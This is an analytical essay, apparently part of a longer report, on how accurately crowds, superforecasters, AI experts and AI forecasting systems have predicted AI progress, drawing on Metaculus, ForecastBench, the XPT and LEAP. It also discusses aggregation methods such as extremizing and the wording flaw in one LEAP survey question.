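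Polls had their largest advantage over markets at the start of long-running questions. That matters for AI, where the most useful forecasts look years ahead and traders have little reason to tie up money for so long. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

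Discussion can reduce forecasters' individual errors, because teammates correct each other's mistakes, but it can also make their errors more correlated, because they may talk each other into the same mistake. In an experiment with AI agents, Alur and colleagues had ten agents research each question separately. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single agent (lower is better). When another AI model read all ten explanations and wrote a final forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

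The score improved to 0.1125 when the model looked up the facts on which the agents disagreed and replaced their mean forecast only when it was highly confident. Human teams may behave differently, but new information seems a better reason to depart from an average than rereading the same arguments.

### Extremizing

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people hold independent pieces of evidence that each justify a forecast of 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4) and forecast 84%, but the mean of the two forecasts is still 70%.

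Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. For a combined forecast *p* and a factor *a* greater than 1:

Extremized forecast = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*, so a factor of 2 turns the 70% into 84%. Forecasters often use √3, about 1.73. Sevilla explains that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found that this value gives the best worst-case performance for large groups, provided that each extra forecast adds less new information than the one before.

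The table applies a factor of √3 to two forecasts. In the XPT, domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| | 70% forecast | 8.6% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| After extremizing | 81% | 1.6% |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.84 → 0.97 |
| Log score if the event happens | −0.36 → −0.21 | −2.45 → −4.11 |
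| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.49 → 0.66 | 0.007 → 0.0003 |

Extremizing treats agreement as if it came from separate evidence. If the experts all doubted AI's mathematical ability for the same reasons, their agreement added little, and extremizing makes a bad forecast much worse. It can also hurt a forecast on the right side of 50%. If events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, extremizing worsens the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.223.

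Neyman and Roughgarden's own method pushes the forecast away from a base rate, which need not be 50%. If *L* is the average log-odds and *L*₀ the log-odds of the base rate, then:

New log-odds = *L*₀ + *a* × (*L* − *L*₀)

With a base rate of 5%, the experts' forecast of 8.6% would rise to 12.6%, because it is above the base rate. With a base rate of 36%, the share of Sevilla's Metaculus questions that resolved "Yes", it would fall to 2.5%. The method therefore needs a reliable base rate, which forecasters of AI milestones rarely have.

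Tests of extremizing on general questions give mixed results. It improved the Brier score of Sevilla's recency-weighted log-odds average from 0.116 to 0.111, although he chose the factor with hindsight. In Alur and colleagues' system, a factor of √3 improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same factor worsened the score of another group of forecasts made by AI, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. None of these tests has separate results for questions about AI, so there is little reason to extremize a forecast about AI unless the forecasters clearly relied on different evidence.

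### How crowds did on AI questions

The XPT's median forecast showed weak signs of beating a prediction of no change, but it did not beat simple trend extrapolation. Its advantage over individual forecasters isn't specific to AI, because the 38 scored questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture.

Metaculus has a longer record on AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the platform's 2023 review, covers 64 yes-or-no questions on which the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Metaculus replied to critics with a simulation showing that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of its forecasts were far from 0 and 1. This is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it doesn't show that the crowd knew much about which events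 would happen.

Metaculus also ran a tournament on AI progress with 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the results. About 70% of the platform's final forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible range. Such a guess gets a log score of 0. The average log score was 0.70 in the tournament, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because scores depend partly on how wide a range each question allowed.

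The crowd hasn't always erred in the same direction on AI. The tournament analysis cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The contest forecast for MATH, made the next month, was far too low.

Two crowds can also differ in accuracy on the same question, so one crowd's record may not apply to another. In the second year of Steinhardt's benchmarks, both Metaculus and Hypermind forecast the scores for June 2023. The MMLU result fell within Metaculus's range but far outside Hypermind's, even though Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news. Hypermind did slightly better on MATH. Two benchmarks are too few to show which platform is better.

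The olympiad gold medal would be a good test of markets against panels, since the XPT panel made its forecasts in 2022. A fair comparison would use Metaculus and Manifold odds from the same months, but no one seems to have published one. Odds from just before the result would favor the markets, because by then traders had seen three more years of progress.

### AI systems as a new kind of crowd

Many AI forecasting systems combine several forecasts. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several AI models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

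Early results supported combining models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in a 2023 study, GPT-4 did not forecast significantly better than assigning every question a 50% probability. In 2024, researchers found that the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament.

Running one model many times and combining the forecasts also helps. Alur and colleagues found that accuracy improved sharply from one run to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen. The variance formula predicts this pattern for correlated errors, and repeated runs of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots.

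Combining AI with a different kind of forecaster can improve accuracy further. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the market price scored 0.111 and Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 (lower is better). A combination that gave the market about two thirds of the weight scored 0.106. Adding the less accurate AI forecasts helped, evidently because the AI and the market made different mistakes.

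### Parity with the best humans

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test did not detect a difference, but this doesn't show that none exists.

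The benchmark has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions concern regularly updated figures such as share prices. AI had matched superforecasters on these by May. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment again objects to the human baseline from 2024, and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The Good Judgment Project's results support the objection about teamwork. The comparison is good evidence that AI matches skilled individuals giving one-off answers, but weaker evidence that it matches a superforecasting team.

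The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, an August 2026 analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to score well, but it isn't possible on questions that have no market.

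Metaculus provides a more current comparison because its professionals and bots answer the same new questions each season. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Ten best bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
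| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still had an edge, and four of the ten beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems, but the leaderboard is public. Together these results are strong evidence that AI is now close to top human performance on general questions.

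### Whether AI can forecast AI

None of these parity results is specific to AI progress. ForecastBench reports scores by question type, and *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* notes that the Metaculus contests mix AI with health, geopolitics and other subjects.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They asked six AI models questions based on 4,760 scientific advances, 1,141 of them in AI. Across all subjects, every model tended to expect advances later than they came, with median errors from four months to more than two years. The models' predicted dates were more accurate for AI than for most other fields.

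In one example, the researchers told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had forecast, so averaging their answers would also have given a date that was too late.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. The researchers told participants to skip advances they recognised, but some participants may have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and the study tested models on their own rather than complete forecasting systems, so today's best systems would probably do better.

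But better general forecasting may not remove the bias toward underestimating AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would not have corrected this mistake, because both groups made it.

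## Superforecasters against AI experts on resolved questions

The fairest way to compare general forecasting skill with knowledge of AI is to ask superforecasters and AI experts the same questions and wait for the answers. Three projects have done this since 2021: Steinhardt's benchmark contest, the XPT and LEAP. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters in all three, though only slightly in LEAP, and both groups nearly always underestimated progress.

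### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's research group asked Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with larger prizes for the later years. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, the test of image classifiers and a test of understanding short videos. Forecasters could enter from August to the end of September 2021.

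The crowd expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022, and the result was about 68%. Like the MATH result, this was in the far tail of the crowd's distribution. The crowd slightly underestimated progress on video and made only a small error on image tampering, so both large errors were on language model benchmarks.

Hypermind's entry form was partly to blame. It capped the width of a distribution, and Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap. Another participant suspected that the form's plot of current scores pulled less informed forecasters towards those scores. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores using software without a cap. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that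 forecast.

At the time, Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He considered himself more bullish than most of his colleagues, but he had still thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were high. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because AI was so far from solving the problems. But no researchers had registered forecasts, so he was comparing the crowd's scored forecasts with conversations he remembered.

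The second year produced better evidence. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and superforecasters and AI experts forecast MATH and MMLU scores in the XPT that summer and autumn. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, and GPT-4 held the MMLU record. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in the summer of 2022, even though Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already have given 74.2%.

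The XPT asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt couldn't score its forecasts against the 2023 results. Instead, he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024, which drew on an extra year of news, to calculate the probability that the result would exceed each XPT group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated group, that probability should be about 5%.

| Chance of a result above the group's 95th percentile | Superforecasters | AI experts |
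|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

The experts looked better on both, even though they gave narrower ranges. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind.

This reversed his impression from the year before, and he offered two explanations. Experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be better forecasters than their colleagues. They also try harder in a contest, where they have to write down a probability and can win a little money, than when someone asks them in a hallway.

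Much of the gap may be due to one piece of news. Google's Minerva system produced the 50.3% result on MATH shortly before the XPT's first forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by October, but these were still below the experts'. Working in a field helps people hear about results within days, which is a different advantage from better judgment about what will happen next.

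One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT declined to answer the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Others later argued that people with inside knowledge should forecast anyway, to make the crowd more accurate, but an employee or tester who has promised secrecy can't. Contests like these therefore probably understate how much insiders know.

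### The XPT's four AI results

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on near-term questions correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. Participants made initial forecasts, argued with people who disagreed, and then made final forecasts.

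The table shows the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes. These outcomes come from the 38 questions that were scored, out of 172. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
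| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they still thought each was less likely than not.

For a benchmark, these numbers presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, so even an excellent forecaster wouldn't give 100%. If a group is well calibrated, the actual results should be spread evenly through its distributions, and the probabilities in the table should average about 50%. We can work out how unlucky a calibrated group would have to be to get an average of *a* or lower on four independent questions. When *a* is no more than 25%:

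Chance of an average of *a* or lower = (4*a*)⁴ / 24

This gives about 1 in 1,000 for the superforecasters' average and 1 in 25 for the experts'. But the four outcomes weren't independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. If a single unknown had settled all four, the chances would be 9.7% (about 1 in 10) for the superforecasters and 24.6% (about 1 in 4) for the experts. The true chances lie somewhere between these two extremes. The superforecasters' forecasts look badly calibrated on most assumptions, while the experts could plausibly have been unlucky.

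The "experts" were also not always AI specialists. So few AI specialists answered some questions about computing that *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* pools them with experts on other risks. About two thirds of the people in that pool specialised in either AI or existential risk in general. The pool's answers were still somewhat better than the superforecasters'. Its estimate of spending on the largest training run, $60 million, matched Epoch AI's, while the superforecasters' estimate was $35 million. The experts' answers implied that spending would rise by 5.7 to 19.5% a year and the superforecasters' by 6.4 to 11%, both far below Epoch AI's range of 34 to 91.4%.

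### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

The overall score is compatible with a clear lead for experts on AI, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. The other 34 covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. If experts were half a standard deviation better on the four AI questions and only 0.06 standard deviations worse on the rest, the two groups would tie overall. The four AI results are therefore a more relevant guide to whom to trust about AI than the overall score, although they are much weaker statistical evidence than 38 results.

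Both groups forecast far more accurately than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Forecasting skill and subject knowledge therefore both seem to help, though the XPT couldn't show which helps more.

Individual participants were less accurate than simple trend extrapolation and even a rule that predicted no change. According to the institute, the two rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. When a rare disaster didn't happen, a participant who had given it a 5% chance scored slightly worse than a rule that had given it none.

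The no-change rule's success tells us little about forecasting AI, because a rule can beat most people over 38 questions and still be useless for the few where the world changes quickly. On MATH, the rule would have predicted a score of about 7% for 2024 if applied when the tournament opened in June 2022, and 50.3% if applied a month later. The actual score passed both numbers within a year.

At least one XPT participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the final forecasts were still too low. This suggests that forecasters can know about a bias without fully correcting for it.

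### Who sits on LEAP

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. The panel also includes the superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public members had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research.

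Only 20 of LEAP's industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP is therefore mainly a test of well-informed outsiders, and its results provide little evidence about what a senior researcher at a leading lab would have predicted.

Murphy and colleagues listed 4,013 experts they hoped to recruit, but only 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey. Among experts in industry, 57 of 1,640 had. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to respond, and their main conclusions didn't change. Weighting can correct for differences in age or profession, but not for any tendency of people with strong opinions about AI to accept the invitation more often.

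LEAP's questions are more carefully designed than those in most surveys of AI researchers. Members see past data and detailed resolution rules, and their pay depends partly on their accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations: 47% of theirs exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

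In those first surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. The type of expertise made almost no difference. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant gap, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry weren't noticeably more optimistic about progress than either.

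Disagreement within the groups was much larger than disagreement between them. A quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on one hard programming benchmark by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Whether someone was a superforecaster or an AI expert is therefore a fairly weak guide to what they predicted.

### LEAP's forecasts against the results

The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more. AI scored 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline.

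The AI Digest's respondents had done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast only 32% for a full year later. On this question, a self-selected crowd of enthusiasts beat a carefully chosen panel of experts, even though the crowd had less recent information.

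The programming benchmark was LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult contest problems. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

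Todd gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

The benchmark is small, however. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's article that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous four leaders had each solved one, covering three different problems, so the new model added only two to the total that AI could solve. With five successes in 15, the 95% interval for a model's true success rate runs from about 15 to 58%. If Todd's figure comes from the same set, the two scores differ by only three problems. The experts' forecast was wrong by either figure, but the size of the error is weak evidence of how much better AI had become at programming.

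Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon and gave 1.5 hours as the starting value. The table shows the median answers to two questions about the time horizon and to an earlier question about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
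| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year in which AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that AI had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and had nearly reached the other two forecasts. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

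The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the older and slower of the two trends that forecasters had been debating. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 8 hours by about September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' two answers were more consistent, since the growth rate implied by their forecast would also reach 8 hours in 2027 and they said 2028. Group medians can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves. But the difference matches the laboratory finding that superforecasters' judgments are unusually coherent.

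The superforecasters also look more accurate on the ForecastBench question, because their date was the earliest and the institute announced probable parity in July 2026, only months after publishing the forecasts. Parity isn't a clear win, so the question may stay open for some time. All three groups, including the superforecasters whose own performance was the standard, seem to have expected the milestone too late.

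### Todd's ranking of the groups

The institute says it wants to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. The fullest public comparison of the groups so far appears to be Todd's, from October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

The claim has the direction right for most of the early LEAP questions and for the XPT, but "most" makes the superforecasters sound further from the experts than they were. In LEAP's first surveys, their forecasts were usually close to the experts' and well above the public's, and on the time horizon they were slightly ahead of both. Todd compared medians on a handful of questions without calculating a combined score, and he wrote before the end-of-2026 questions had closed. He also graded his own forecasts alongside those of the panel he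 belongs to, although he is open about his bad misses.

His ranking is more convincing about the error both groups shared than about which group did better. On FrontierMath, the experts' forecast missed the result by much more than the experts and superforecasters probably differed from each other, so someone who relied on the better group would still have been badly surprised.

### The question about rapid progress

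LEAP's most widely quoted early result came from a question with a serious flaw. The question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The survey asked the panel what percentage of LEAP members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of the world, not for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, who had criticised the survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, noticed the discrepancy. The pseudonymous writer titotal then worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

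An example close to one of titotal's shows why the wording matters. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. Her expected share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores this answer by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although her belief is still 23%. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question as one about probability.

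The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's verdict on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but forecasts of the verdict can still be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the mistake affected one question and none of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly what they believe. That seems right, because even with the report corrected, nobody can tell which question the respondents were answering.

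The correction doesn't address Bouchard's original complaint, which was about a different problem. Even the slow scenario, the slowest on offer, has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A sceptic therefore has to choose a future he may think very unlikely, and the descriptions may make fast progress seem more normal. If so, the bias would have pushed the panel towards faster forecasts. The benchmark questions have neither problem, since forecasters predict a score that anyone can look up.

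### How the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first survey about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

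| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters revised their answers about twice as far as the experts did, and the gap between the groups halved. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century nine months later. This fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that superforecasters readily revise their forecasts, but they also had more room to revise upward. Nobody can score either answer before 2040, so the revisions show that the groups converged but not that they became more accurate.

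About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Many of those who had underestimated AI on the benchmarks evidently didn't consider this much evidence of how important AI would eventually be.

The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on nearly all office-type tasks at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. On this question and on the 8-hour time horizon, the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did, although they had previously been the more cautious group.

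### What the comparisons have in common

In all three projects, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve. The experts were closer in the XPT and, until 2026, usually a little closer in LEAP. No test shows superforecasters with a clear lead on AI capabilities, though one would expect such a lead if general forecasting skill mattered most.

But the three projects contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Steinhardt's comparison of experts with superforecasters used the XPT's forecasts, which leaves four outcomes from the XPT and three main ones from LEAP (FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon). All seven measure what language models can do in mathematics, programming or exam-style tests, so they are probably correlated. By the formula used for correlated forecasters, seven outcomes are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones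 at a correlation of 0.3, and only 1.5 at a correlation of 0.6. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it seems reasonable to treat the whole record as two or three surprises, perhaps one when models learned to reason through mathematics problems in 2022 and another when progress sped up after 2024. That is enough to doubt that a geopolitical record is the best qualification for forecasting AI, but not to say how large the experts' advantage is or whether it will last.

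Defenders of superforecasting can reply that these projects, like ForecastBench, left out much of what makes superforecasters good. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) includes the work of choosing good questions, in addition to teamwork and updating. The objection has some force against LEAP, because ninety minutes on a survey is very little compared with following a question for months. It has less force against the XPT, where superforecasters spent weeks exchanging arguments with experts and could revise their numbers before the end.

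Lack of expertise is a better excuse for the superforecasters' weaker results, but it implies that expertise matters. The superforecasters seem to have been slow to hear about Minerva, and a weekly briefing might have closed much of the gap with the experts. If so, comparing superforecasters with and without such a briefing would be more useful than comparing them with experts. None of the three projects randomly assigned people to receive a briefing.

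The last reply is that the questions matter too little. Several superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted that AI would soon beat them on ForecastBench but argued that this would prove little, because many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and repeated testing gives some AI system a chance to win by luck. They may be right about what the milestone means, but the forecasts were about when AI would reach a score, and a forecaster who thinks a benchmark is easy to beat for the wrong reasons should predict that AI will beat it sooner. By contrast, a few months before the institute announced parity, another superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI".

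## Whether people who expected fast progress were skilled or lucky

When superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, the group that expected more progress was usually more accurate. That group may have understood AI better, or it may have been lucky. AI has mostly moved faster than the average forecast since 2021, so anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have scored well on many questions at once, whether or not they understood AI better. Someone who simply felt in 2021 that AI was about to take off would now have a good record on mathematics, programming and exam questions because of that one guess.

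### One guess, many correct answers

Suppose a crowd expects AI to score 50% on each of five benchmarks. Ada knows nothing about the benchmarks but thinks the crowd is too cautious, so she forecasts 60% for all of them. Ben knows exactly how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but he expects slow progress overall. The table shows the results in a fast year and in a slow year, when every score is 20 points lower.

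| Benchmark | Ada | Ben | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 35% | 50% | 30% |
| E | 60% | 25% | 40% | 20% |

In the fast year Ada's typical error is 14 points and Ben's is 15, so Ada wins. In the slow year hers is 24 points and his is 5. We can split each person's error into two parts:

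Average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Ben's errors in the fast year are all the same size, so their variance is zero and his whole score comes from misjudging the overall pace. Ada's errors average zero, so her whole score comes from failing to tell the benchmarks apart. A change in the overall pace affects the part of a score that comes from average error, but not the part that comes from variance.

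All forecasters are also judged against the same pace of AI progress. If progress has an even chance of beating the median forecast each year, someone who always predicts faster progress than the median has a one-in-eight chance of looking accurate three years in a row. Everyone else who does the same will look accurate in the same three years, so their shared success adds no evidence of skill.

A forecaster with real insight should also recognise where progress will be slow and be able to rank questions by how much AI will improve on them. Someone who simply expects fast progress everywhere will tend to be wrong about the areas where AI improves slowly. A skilled forecaster's intervals should contain the result about as often as she says they will, but this alone is weak evidence of skill because anyone can state wide intervals.

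### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is a useful test because its 421 respondents, as a group, already expected fast progress. Nine in ten expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less.

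The respondents forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. Some answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and some afterwards.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
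| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Predicting even faster progress than this group did therefore didn't consistently improve accuracy in 2025, which makes that year a better test of insight than one in which every result exceeded the median forecast.

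Two of the results are less firm than the others. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have beaten it if tested. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it, so the share of intervals given for that benchmark may be based on the older figure.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. Their mean leaderboard score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected them later, on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

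This counts against treating early AI timelines as a sign of forecasting skill. We can learn little from it about real sceptics, because hardly any took part. A person's timeline is also an imperfect measure of how fast they expect benchmark scores to rise. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, but Epoch AI traces much of his disagreement with Eli Lifland to how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

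Comparing gains in log-odds gives a rough check on whether the crowd could rank the benchmarks by progress. From the scores after o3, the median respondent expected gains of 1.5 on OSWorld, 1.1 on Cybench, 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on FrontierMath. The actual gains were 2.1, 2.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The crowd correctly expected OSWorld and Cybench to rise most, but greatly underestimated their lead over SWE-bench Verified. This suggests some insight, although there were only four benchmarks and a third of the respondents had answered before the o3 scores came out.

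Fewer than two in five respondents gave valid intervals for any benchmark, but those who did were well calibrated. The percentages in the table correspond to 557 of 684 intervals containing the outcome, or 81%, compared with 80% for perfect calibration. However, all 684 intervals depend on the same five outcomes.

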